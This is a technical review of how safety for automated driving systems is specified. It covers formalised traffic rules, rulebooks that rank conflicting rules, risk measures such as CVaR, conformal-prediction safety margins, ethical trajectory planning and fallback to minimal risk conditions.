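Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, translate one paragraph of the German road traffic regulations, § 5(4), which covers overtaking. They distinguish two stages. "Codification" puts the structure of the rule into logic, and "concretisation" defines what its words mean in terms of positions and speeds. The codified rules are short:

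- Always, if the car is beginning to overtake, it is at a safe distance from the vehicle behind it in the left lane.
- Always, the car is starting to merge back if and only if it has left enough room to return.
- Always, if the car is finishing its return, it is at a safe distance from the vehicle it has overtaken.

Concretisation took more work. The law says that an overtaking driver must not endanger anyone following, but courts have held that the overtaking driver may make a following driver slow down if that driver can do so safely. The researchers therefore interpret "endangered" as a breach of the safe distance. They define overtaking by dividing it at four moments: when the car touches the lane divider, when it is fully in the left lane, when it touches the divider again, and when it is fully back in its original lane.

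The researchers prove the geometry and the safe-distance test correct in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The test extends one by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. Their test was for the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty that does not clearly define how large a safe distance is. The newer version adds a reaction time and gives the correct gap for the earlier example of a car behind a weakly braking lorry, where the RSS formula gives the wrong one.

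Rizaldi and colleagues did not check any recorded human driving. They tested the rules on one simulated manoeuvre, in which planning software overtook a car doing 40 km/h, starting at 60 km/h itself. The manoeuvre broke only the merging rule. "If and only if" requires the car to start merging at the very moment when it has enough room, and it started later. The researchers then weakened the rule so that the car may merge only when there is room, and the manoeuvre passed. But the weaker rule no longer contains the legal duty to return "as soon as possible", so a car that stayed in the left lane for the rest of the trip would obey it. A deadline would preserve the duty:

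$$\square\big(\text{room to return} \rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,5]}\,\text{merging}\big)$$

or "always, if there is room to return, the car starts merging within five seconds". LTL has no deadlines, and the researchers acknowledge that STL would suit this rule better. The five seconds are invented, and someone with legal authority would have to choose the real value.

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff hoped that proofs would settle liability, because a vehicle that provably obeys every rule could not be responsible for a collision. This would hold only if courts accepted their definitions as well as their logic.

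### How often human drivers break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues based their motorway rules on German traffic law, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first wrote each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then translated it into MTL. They tested eight of their nine rules on drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, with each vehicle recorded for several seconds. The table shows the five rules that at least one vehicle broke.

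| Rule | How the researchers made it measurable | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Braking formula with a reaction time of 0.3 s, and 3 s to recover from a cut-in | 37.1% |
| Obey speed limits | Mainly the posted limit, and 80 km/h for lorries | 22.1% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | With a safe gap, no more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead | 5.1% |
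| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | In queues and congestion, less than 20 km/h faster is allowed | 0.8% |
| Do not impede traffic | Less than 54 km/h below the highest permitted speed | 0.2% |

63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule. The rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, so fewer than 2% of vehicles broke more than one. Most drivers who followed too closely were not speeding, perhaps because a driver stuck behind another vehicle has less opportunity to speed.

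The safe-distance result is striking because the researchers' parameters are lenient. They assume that the following car can brake at 10 m/s² and the car ahead at 10.5. If both are doing 30 m/s, the required gap is

$$30 \times 0.3 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 10} - \frac{30^2}{2 \times 10.5} \approx 11\ \text{m}$$

compared with 83 metres under the RSS parameters used earlier. A car closing on a slower one needs more room, about 29 metres at 35 m/s behind a car doing 30. No human reacts in 0.3 seconds, so a realistic reaction time would have put still more drivers in breach.

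The other three rules had perfect compliance because the recordings contained no stopped vehicles, U-turns, reversing or traffic jams. In logic, "if $P$, then $Q$" is true whenever $P$ is false, so a driver who never meets a traffic jam satisfies any rule that applies only in traffic jams.

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised German intersection rules on stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. They gave each sign a priority number, for example 5 for following a priority road, 2 for a give-way sign and 1 for a stop sign. Under these rules, one way a car can endanger another is by making it brake at 1 m/s² or more when the two are within 15 metres of each other in their shared part of the intersection. The rules leave out pedestrians and cyclists and assume a clear view.

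At two German intersections recorded by drone, almost all drivers gave priority correctly. About 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most of the vehicles counted never passed a stop sign. If only a quarter did, for example, 40% of those broke the rule. Many violators rolled slowly across the line, and some stopped on it or just past it. In a simulator, 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but they behaved randomly, so the figure doesn't show how often human drivers break it.

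### When rules conflict

If a specification treats every traffic rule as absolute, an ADS may have no permissible way to continue. For example, when a van is parked in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle, an ADS behind it can wait, squeeze past within its lane or cross the line.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a method developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule can measure how long the car speeds and by how much, so a car that has to speed will do so as little as possible. For collisions, the score can be the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies, so braking lowers the score even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

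A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. The ranking can be a partial order, which leaves some pairs of rules unranked relative to each other. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. The options for passing the van, with invented numbers, are as follows.

| Option | Collision | Blocked | Less than 1 m from the van | Over the solid line |
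|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 0.7 m short | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 s |

Suppose avoiding collisions ranks highest, then not being blocked, with the clearance and solid-line rules below both and unranked relative to each other. Waiting is worse than squeezing past or crossing the line, because it violates a higher-ranked rule. The other two options are incomparable, since each violates a rule that the other obeys. Censi and colleagues consider it useful to leave such options unranked when the choice between them does not matter. In this case it matters, so the developer ranks one rule above the other. If clearance outranks the solid line, the ADS crosses the line.

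Now suppose a car is coming the other way. Crossing the line would cause a collision, so the ADS must either wait or squeeze past. Under this rulebook it squeezes past with 30 centimetres to spare, even though it could have waited five seconds for the other car to go by. The problem is mainly the "blocked" rule, not the ranking, because the rule treats a short wait and a permanent obstruction as equally bad. If the rule counted only waiting time beyond 20 seconds, the ADS could wait for the oncoming car without violating any rule and then cross the line.

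In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car cannot stop for an obstacle and could avoid it only by hitting an oncoming vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. They present this ranking as a full expression of RSS. It has the same weakness as any rule about blame. Taken literally, it means the car should accept a fatal crash caused by someone else to avoid a scratch for which it would be at fault. A developer could fix this by ranking the avoidance of serious injury above both rules.

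### Ranks or weights?

The usual alternative is to multiply each violation by a weight and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose each second over the line adds 1 point and each metre of missing clearance adds 5. Crossing the line for three seconds scores 3 and squeezing past with 0.7 metres too little clearance scores 3.5, so the ADS crosses. If the parked vehicle is a long lorry and crossing takes four seconds, crossing scores 4 and the ADS squeezes past instead. It gives the longer vehicle less clearance as a side effect of the weights, although nobody decided that it should. Enough minor violations can also outweigh a serious one, so the ADS could in principle choose a collision over a long delay.

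Strict ranking prevents such trades but ignores how large one violation is relative to another. If the clearance rule outranks the solid-line rule, an ADS will drive on the wrong side of the road for ten seconds to gain a centimetre of clearance. If the top rule were to minimise the probability of a collision, the car would stay parked. Developers can avoid this by ignoring violations below a tolerance.

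Censi and colleagues combine the two approaches by allowing weighted sums only among rules of equal rank. They also let developers rank rules that had no order between them or add new rules at the bottom, and they prove that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. A country could therefore add local rules to an international rulebook without weakening its protections. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning values such as the minimum clearance from local driving data, and argue that this can't compromise safety as long as the safety rules rank higher. This argument is too optimistic for clearance because clearance is itself a safety margin.

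### Absolute rules and limits on frequency

A regulator that tests an ADS must decide which violations to tolerate. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose a scoring scheme for a British database of test scenarios. An ADS that breaks an absolute rule in even one test fails altogether. For example, when other road users behave reasonably, the ADS must not collide with anything or break a traffic rule. When another road user behaves unreasonably, a collision or broken traffic rule receives a severity level, and the regulator limits how often each level may occur. It also limits how often the ADS may reduce safety margins or drive inconsiderately.

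Let $\lambda$ be the maximum permitted hourly rate of outcomes of a given severity or worse in a type of scenario, and let $e$ be the number of times the scenario occurs per hour of driving. The permitted share of tests with such an outcome is $\lambda/e$. If the limit is one serious outcome in ten million hours and the scenario occurs once in 100 hours, at most one test in 100,000 may end that way. The limit includes worse outcomes because otherwise an ADS with too many minor violations could improve its result by having crashes instead.

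This scheme handles the parked van sensibly because it can allow a reduced margin occasionally but not routinely. However, its limits apply to each type of scenario separately, so the regulator would also need to limit the total across all types.

### Planning with formal rules

The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes several ways to build traffic rules into the software that plans a car's path. A rule that reduces to an inequality, such as a minimum gap, can be a hard constraint, which excludes every path that breaks it. Rules that allow exceptions can become penalties on paths that break them. One planner looks up the regulations for the scene around the car and removes forbidden manoeuvres from its options, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. In an experimental system, a large language model is given the relevant law and generates advice for the planner, such as to stop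 for a school bus with flashing lights.

These formalizations cover only part of the traffic code. Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire code "arduous", and researchers often start with a subset such as motorway driving or simple intersections. Rules are also harder to use in planning than to check afterwards. Under the German intersection rules, a car may endanger another by occupying their shared space less than a second before the other arrives. A full recording shows when the other car arrived, but a planner has to predict it.

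Both uses depend on perception. If an ADS mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, its own monitor will report that it obeyed the stop-sign rule, because the software detected no stop sign.

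## How can a specification limit risk when outcomes are uncertain?

An ADS has to choose a manoeuvre before it knows how other people will move, and its sensor measurements of where those people are now may be wrong. Any manoeuvre therefore has several possible outcomes. A specification can limit how likely the bad outcomes are, how bad they are, or a combination of the two.

### Four ways to limit a loss

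Let $Z$ be the loss from a manoeuvre, where zero means no harm. An expected-harm limit caps the average loss over many repetitions:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le c$$

A chance constraint caps the probability of a loss greater than some value $z$:

$$P(Z > z) \le \alpha$$

Value at risk (VaR) turns this around by fixing the probability and asking for the loss. It is the smallest loss that the manoeuvre exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

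$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}$$

Requiring $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le z$ is the same as imposing the chance constraint. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{VaR}_\tau(Z)\, d\tau$$

Suppose manoeuvre A has a 1% chance of a loss of 10, manoeuvre B has a 0.1% chance of a loss of 100, and both are otherwise harmless. The figures and units are invented.

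| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any loss | 1% | 0.1% |
| VaR at 0.5% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR at 1% | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.5% | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR at 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

An expected-harm limit cannot distinguish A from B. A chance constraint that allows a loss of any size at most 0.5% of the time rejects A and admits B, and it would still admit B if B's loss were 10,000. A CVaR limit of 50 over the worst 0.1% of outcomes rejects B and admits A. Over the worst 1%, the same limit admits both, because B causes no harm in nine tenths of those outcomes. A CVaR limit is therefore incomplete without the fraction of outcomes it covers.

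In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider chance constraints to be suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not for losses that vary in size. Road collisions fit both descriptions, since their severity also varies, from a scrape to several deaths. A developer who uses chance constraints for them needs a separate one for each level of severity.

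### What should a sensible risk measure do?

Majumdar and Pavone borrow their answer from finance. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner pay a deposit to cover whatever the robot might cost, including crashes. The risk measure is the rule that sets the deposit, and they propose six axioms for it:

- **Monotonicity:** if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
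- **Translation invariance:** a certain extra cost of $100 adds $100 to the deposit.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- **Comonotone additivity:** if the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- **Law invariance:** robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

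| Measure | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, worst case, CVaR | None |
| VaR | Subadditivity |
| Mean plus standard semi-deviation (a penalty for above-average losses) | Comonotone additivity |
| Entropic risk (which weights large losses exponentially) | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | All except translation invariance and law invariance |

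(Majumdar and Pavone list mean plus variance as failing translation invariance too, but adding a constant to every cost leaves the variance unchanged, so it passes.)

Roboticists often use mean plus variance, so its failure is the most surprising. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 for the same disturbances. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores about 3.44, so a robot that minimises the score picks the worse controller. The second scores lower because its costs vary less, even though they vary less only because its best case is worse.

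Value at risk (VaR) can cause problems for safety budgets because a system's VaR can exceed the sum of its parts' VaRs. Take two independent robots, each with a 0.4% chance of a loss of 10. At the 0.5% level, each has a VaR of zero. Together they have about a 0.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is 10. An engineer who gives each subsystem its own VaR limit or chance constraint therefore can't assume that the whole system meets the same constraint. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem because a system's CVaR never exceeds the sum of its parts' CVaRs.

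According to Majumdar and Pavone, the international committee that sets banking standards changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. The argument applies only partly to robots. A bank can offset losses on one asset with gains on another, but a robot that works well does nothing for a person injured by another robot. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt whether the two additivity axioms suit low-level control, where a humanoid robot cannot treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze steady as separate tasks.

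Expected loss, CVaR and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms also don't determine which one to use. One reason to prefer CVaR is that it allows for mistakes in the probabilities. CVaR at 0.1% equals the highest expected loss if any outcome could be up to 1,000 times as likely as the engineer estimated. For B, a 0.1% chance of losing 100 could then be a certainty, so the CVaR is 100.

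### Limits per step and per trip

A chance constraint with a small limit per second can still allow a large risk over a year. A limit of 10⁻⁶ per second permits a violation probability of up to about 0.36% over an hour. If violations in different seconds are independent, a car that runs at the limit for 300 hours a year has a 66% chance of at least one violation that year. To keep deaths to the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per second.

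The length of the step matters just as much, because applying the same 10⁻⁶ limit every tenth of a second instead of every second would permit ten times the risk. But many planners look several seconds ahead and replan constantly. A planner that checks the next four seconds ten times a second may count the same hazard 40 times, so adding up its limits would overstate the risk. A specification should therefore set a limit for a whole trip or hour and let the developer divide it into steps.

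Even a limit on the whole trip can produce contradictions if the robot reassesses it on the way. Suppose a delivery robot has two possible routes, and chance decides which one is open, with each equally likely. On one, the loss is 40 one time in three and otherwise zero. On the other, it is always 20. The average loss over the worst two thirds of outcomes is 20 on either route, so both meet a CVaR limit of 20 at that level. But before the robot knows which route is open, the average over the worst two thirds of all possible outcomes is 25, so the trip exceeds the same limit.

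Majumdar and Pavone call this a failure of time consistency. They propose applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. Here, each route has a value of 20, so the trip also has a value of 20. They admit that the number is hard to interpret after many steps. A regulator could explain "the average of the worst 1% of trips" to the public much more easily than a CVaR of CVaRs nested over many steps.

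### Probability in temporal logic

Probabilistic temporal logics attach probabilities to rules about time. The attachment can go in two places, and the difference is large. For the two cars in one lane, an engineer could write

$$P_{\ge 0.999}\big[\,\square_{[0,3600]}\; g(t) \ge 27.8\,\big]$$

or "with probability at least 99.9%, the gap stays at or above 27.8 metres for the whole hour". The engineer could also write

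$$\square_{[0,3600]}\; P\big(g(t) \ge 27.8\big) \ge 0.999$$

or "at every moment of the hour, the probability that the gap is at least 27.8 metres is at least 99.9%". The first formula allows a breach in at most one hour in a thousand. The second allows an average of 3.6 seconds of breach in every hour. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) notes that several probabilistic versions of STL take the second approach, with chance constraints on individual comparisons. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) puts general risk measures into STL and builds up the meaning of a formula one operator at a time.

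Probabilities can also go inside a rule. "Whenever the radar fails, the car stops within ten seconds with probability at least 99.9%" becomes

$$\square\big(\text{radar fails} \rightarrow P_{\ge 0.999}[\,\lozenge_{[0,10]}\,\text{stationary}\,]\big)$$

The probability that a car obeys a rule doesn't measure how narrowly the car obeys or breaks it. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang et al., 2022) uses the STL robustness score, which is the margin by which a run obeys a rule. The paper reverses the score's sign so that a narrower margin counts as a larger loss, then applies VaR or CVaR.

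Four neural-network steering controllers each drove a double left turn 1,000 times in CARLA, a driving simulator. The rule was to stay within 2.25 metres of the intended path at all times. Two controllers had incomplete information and obeyed the rule in only 0.5% and 36% of runs. The other two had full information. One imitated an expert controller, and the other had learned a mathematical boundary around the safe states. The table gives upper bounds, each with 99% confidence, on the reversed score in metres, where lower is better.

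| Measure | Imitation controller | Boundary controller |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| VaR, worst 15% | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| CVaR, worst 15% | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Runs that obeyed the rule | 97.5% | 86.3% |

The boundary controller does better on average, but its worst results are worse. Its failures occur at the start of the run, when the car may be up to a metre off course. When Lindemann and colleagues ignored the first ten seconds, it satisfied the rule every time and was the safer of the two controllers on every measure.

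The ranking by VaR at 15% is solid because the plausible ranges for the two controllers don't overlap. The upper bounds on CVaR rule nothing out, because the researchers clipped the reversed score to at most 1.25 metres and both bounds are above that. By the formula behind the bounds, narrowing the margin above the estimated CVaR to 10 centimetres would take about 230,000 runs. For the worst 0.1% of outcomes instead of the worst 15%, it would take about 35 million. CVaR therefore takes the most runs to measure for rare disasters, where it is most useful.

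### Turning past errors into a safety margin

A chance constraint on hitting a pedestrian needs some idea of where the pedestrian could go. Neural networks predict this fairly well, but usually without a trustworthy margin of error. Conformal prediction supplies one from the predictor's past mistakes. A developer runs the predictor on $k$ recordings that it didn't see in training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest, $R_{(1)}$ to $R_{(k)}$. For a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the margin is

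$$C = R_{(p)}, \qquad p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and $\delta$ = 10%, $p$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the developer draws a circle of that radius around each new prediction. The pedestrian will be inside it at least 90% of the time. The reasoning is short. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This probability is called the coverage. A poor predictor doesn't spoil it, but produces larger circles.

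*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds a planner on this idea. If the car must stay half a metre from a pedestrian and the margin is 0.8 metres, the planner keeps 1.3 metres from the predicted position. To limit the failure probability to $\delta$ over a mission of $T$ steps, the planner allows each step a failure probability of only $\delta/T$. With $\delta$ = 5% and 20 steps, the limit for each step is 0.25%.

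In one simulation, all the predictions for a mission stayed within their margins in 498 of 500 test cases, well above the promised 95%. In 100 CARLA runs, a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians broke its distance rule once, where the theory permits five violations. The CARLA result is encouraging but doesn't test the guarantee as stated, because the planner departed from the theory. The researchers used the smallest margin they had calculated for each look-ahead time, divided the failure probability by 30 although the run had 60 steps, and let the planner relax the distance rule when it found no other solution.

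A 95% guarantee also falls far short of the risk limits that regulators discuss. Guaranteeing a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for even a single prediction takes about ten million recordings, and with fewer the formula gives an infinite margin. The real collision rate may be much lower than $\delta$, because leaving the circle does not always lead to a collision, but conformal prediction does not establish how much lower.

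### What the coverage guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires new situations to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that someone who shuffled them together could not tell which were new. Successive moments of one drive are not independent, so a developer who counts each as a separate recording will be overconfident. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the clearance around a planned path, and it treats a whole driving session as one unit for this reason. It also requires developers to fix their planning method before they calibrate it.

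Coverage is also an average. Suppose the circle contains 97% of pedestrians who walk straight on but only 27% of those who turn towards the road. If 90% of pedestrians walk straight on, overall coverage is the promised 90%, yet the circle misses 73% of the pedestrians in danger.

The guarantee is also an average over the recordings that the developer happened to collect. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeated the calibration 1,000 times on nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving. The standard method reached its 90% target on average, but only 55.4% of the individual calibrations did. A manufacturer calibrates once before deployment, so it would want a stricter version that reaches the target in, say, 90% of calibrations. Such versions exist, but they require wider margins.

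Calibration works well when conditions stay the same. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), it brought the coverage of two motorway predictors close to their 95% target. But changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and other conditions can invalidate a margin after deployment (*When Environments Shift*, 2026). A developer who knows what kind of change to expect can correct for it. In one of the nuScenes experiments, a predictor was calibrated on straight driving and tested on turns, and a method that allowed for the difference achieved 90.5% coverage.

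Another response is to adjust the margin while driving, widening it after each miss. In tests of robots moving through crowds, *CoCoNav* (2026) found that one widely used adaptive method repeatedly produced an infinite margin after conditions changed. An infinite margin means people could be anywhere, so no path counts as safe. With two methods that kept the margin bounded, the robot reached the goal in every run with eight pedestrians.

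The hardest change to allow for is one the car causes. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may step back from a fast one, so recordings made around the slow car no longer apply. A smaller margin leads to bolder driving, which changes how people move and so changes the correct margin. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from the car. When they calibrated the margins once and never updated them, coverage fell to almost zero against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after each change of plan also failed at first, and coverage recovered only when the plan stopped changing.

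Their repair enlarges the margin before each new plan takes effect. If $q$ is the margin that was right for the old plan, the new one is

$$r = q + \beta \times (\text{size of the change in the plan})$$

where $\beta$ limits how far people's paths can shift in response. The margin settled at about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 for the methods that lost coverage, and coverage stayed at the target. The method needs a value for $\beta$ and a starting margin already known to be safe. In a simulation, the researchers can derive both from the equations that move the pedestrian. On a street, somebody has to estimate how strongly people react to a car, and a low estimate voids the guarantee.

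Losing coverage does not always lead to a crash. For example, a pedestrian who backs away from the car leaves the predicted region but is safer as a result. In a second simulation, with small drones that had learned to avoid each other, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues saw no collisions under any of the methods.

### Sharing risk among road users

All these limits concern a single total loss, but a car's position in its lane also affects who bears the risk. Moving left to give a cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Gleirscher observes in *Risk Structures* (2019) that planners treat risk either as a constraint or as a quantity to minimise. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) does both, and calculates the risk separately for each person.

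Their planner generates many possible paths. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes that road user's speed. Suppose road users A and B have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast one is moving relative to the other just before they collide. The change for A is

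$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. A curve fitted to American crash records converts a change in speed into a probability of serious injury. The model excludes age and sex by design.

The planner then discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. For example, it stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky. It ranks the remaining paths by comfort, progress and four ethical principles:

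- minimise the average risk
- keep differences in risk between people small
- minimise the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely
- give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger

In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with a selfish one that considered only its own occupants and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner gave pedestrians and cyclists markedly lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. In the crashes that occurred in simulation, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. There were too few crashes for this to refute the method, but the benefit so far is mostly in the planner's own risk estimates. The researchers left the responsibility principle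 out of the test because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

A planner that adds the principles together can choose a path that is worse for everyone. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 4 and a passenger to a risk of 1, in some small unit, and another exposes both to 5. The first path has an average risk of 2.5 and a difference of 3, for a total of 5.5. The second has an average of 5 and no difference, for a total of 5. If the two principles have equal weight and nothing else differs, the planner takes the second path because its total is lower, even though both people face more risk. A developer could prevent this by first discarding any path that is worse for everyone than another available path.

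Weighting risk by responsibility is harder to fix. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the software can't tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or running from an attacker. A child who chases a ball breaks the same rule as an adult who assumes the car will stop. The planner never reduces anyone's weight to zero, but it protects some people less because of a guess about blame.

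*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) objects that risk-minimising planners calculate risk only from the car's point of view, which leaves out the uncertainty of pedestrians who have to guess what the car will do. The paper's planner can calculate risk from different viewpoints, and the results generally differ. The planner drives more conservatively when other people would find its plans hard to predict.

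Like other per-step limits, the maximum acceptable risk does not cap the risk of a whole trip, because it applies to one planned path and the car plans a new path at every step. The planner also takes each person's risk to be the highest risk at any single moment of the path, which can be well below the risk over the whole path.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose values for the maximum risk or the weights. They want all road users to agree on these values, but they also think it's important to let individual users choose. An owner who could set the weights could make the car prioritize its occupants' safety over that of a nearby cyclist, who would have no say in the choice.

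## What must a vehicle do when it can no longer drive safely?

An ADS will eventually encounter a situation it cannot handle within its rules and risk limits, such as a failed sensor, a flooded road or a passenger who ignores a request to take over. It then needs a fallback, a manoeuvre that ends the trip somewhere the vehicle can wait for help. The manoeuvre should leave the vehicle in a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. The 2026 UN rules call this a mitigated risk condition.

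### What counts as a fallback

According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the minimal risk condition in J3016 is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be completed". The human driver must bring the vehicle to this condition at level 3, and the ADS must do so at levels 4 and 5.

A UK paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the triggers under the UN rules as collisions, faults, a remote command to shut the feature down, departure from the ODD, and a user who fails to take over. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway propose a firmer rule for users who fail to take over. The ADS would stop the handover and start the fallback if the user was still not suitably engaged when the transition time ran out.

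The UN rules specify when the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should do so or where it should stop. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives examples of where the vehicle might stop: in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

One number does apply to the fallback, a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². A GlobalAutoRegs entry from May 2026 recorded that drafters had removed the square brackets marking this value as unsettled. A car doing 15 m/s that brakes at this rate stops in 3.75 seconds and 28 metres. Braking this gently mostly benefits whoever is behind. A driver following at the same speed who reacts in one second and also brakes at 4 m/s² needs a gap of 15 metres if the ADS slows at 4 m/s², but 29 metres if it slows at 8 m/s². An ADS about to hit someone still has to brake as hard as it can, so the threshold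 makes more sense for planned stops than for emergencies.

The same amendment replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", but the summary gives no reason for the change. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), the UN group had earlier preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best available solutions. "Mitigated" may go further in the same direction, since it implies that the vehicle has reduced the risk but not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

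### Is a stop in a live lane good enough?

An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that J3016 leaves this question open, and proposes splitting the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state that the vehicle can reach given all its limitations, including those of the ADS. The "expected" condition is the state that it should reach given the limitations of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not of the ADS. The two can differ even when the car stops in exactly the same place:

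- If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected.
- If a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable, the same is true.
- If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the ADS may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is still the shoulder, so the ADS has failed.

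Without this distinction, the definition of level 4 becomes circular. An ADS that can only stop in its own lane would always reach "its" minimal risk condition and so qualify as level 4, although such a feature has long been the standard example of level 3. But according to the essay, the line between an ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

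The UN drafters have not settled the matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed in April 2026 that features with and without a fallback user should both aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD. The drafters then recommended postponing an explanation of how the two kinds of feature differ until the next phase of work, because they had not fully explored the issue. SAE also pointed out a gap in reporting. A manufacturer must report that a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not that it reached one in an unsafe place, such as a railway crossing, or that it came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

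*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that vehicles need a hierarchy of stopping places to cope with different kinds of degradation. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (laser sensor) might stop immediately.

BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) offers guidance on choosing between such options by considering the risk of the manoeuvre as well as the risk of the stopped condition. In the simplest case the two add up:

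$$R = R_{\text{manoeuvre}} + r_{\text{stopped}} \times T$$

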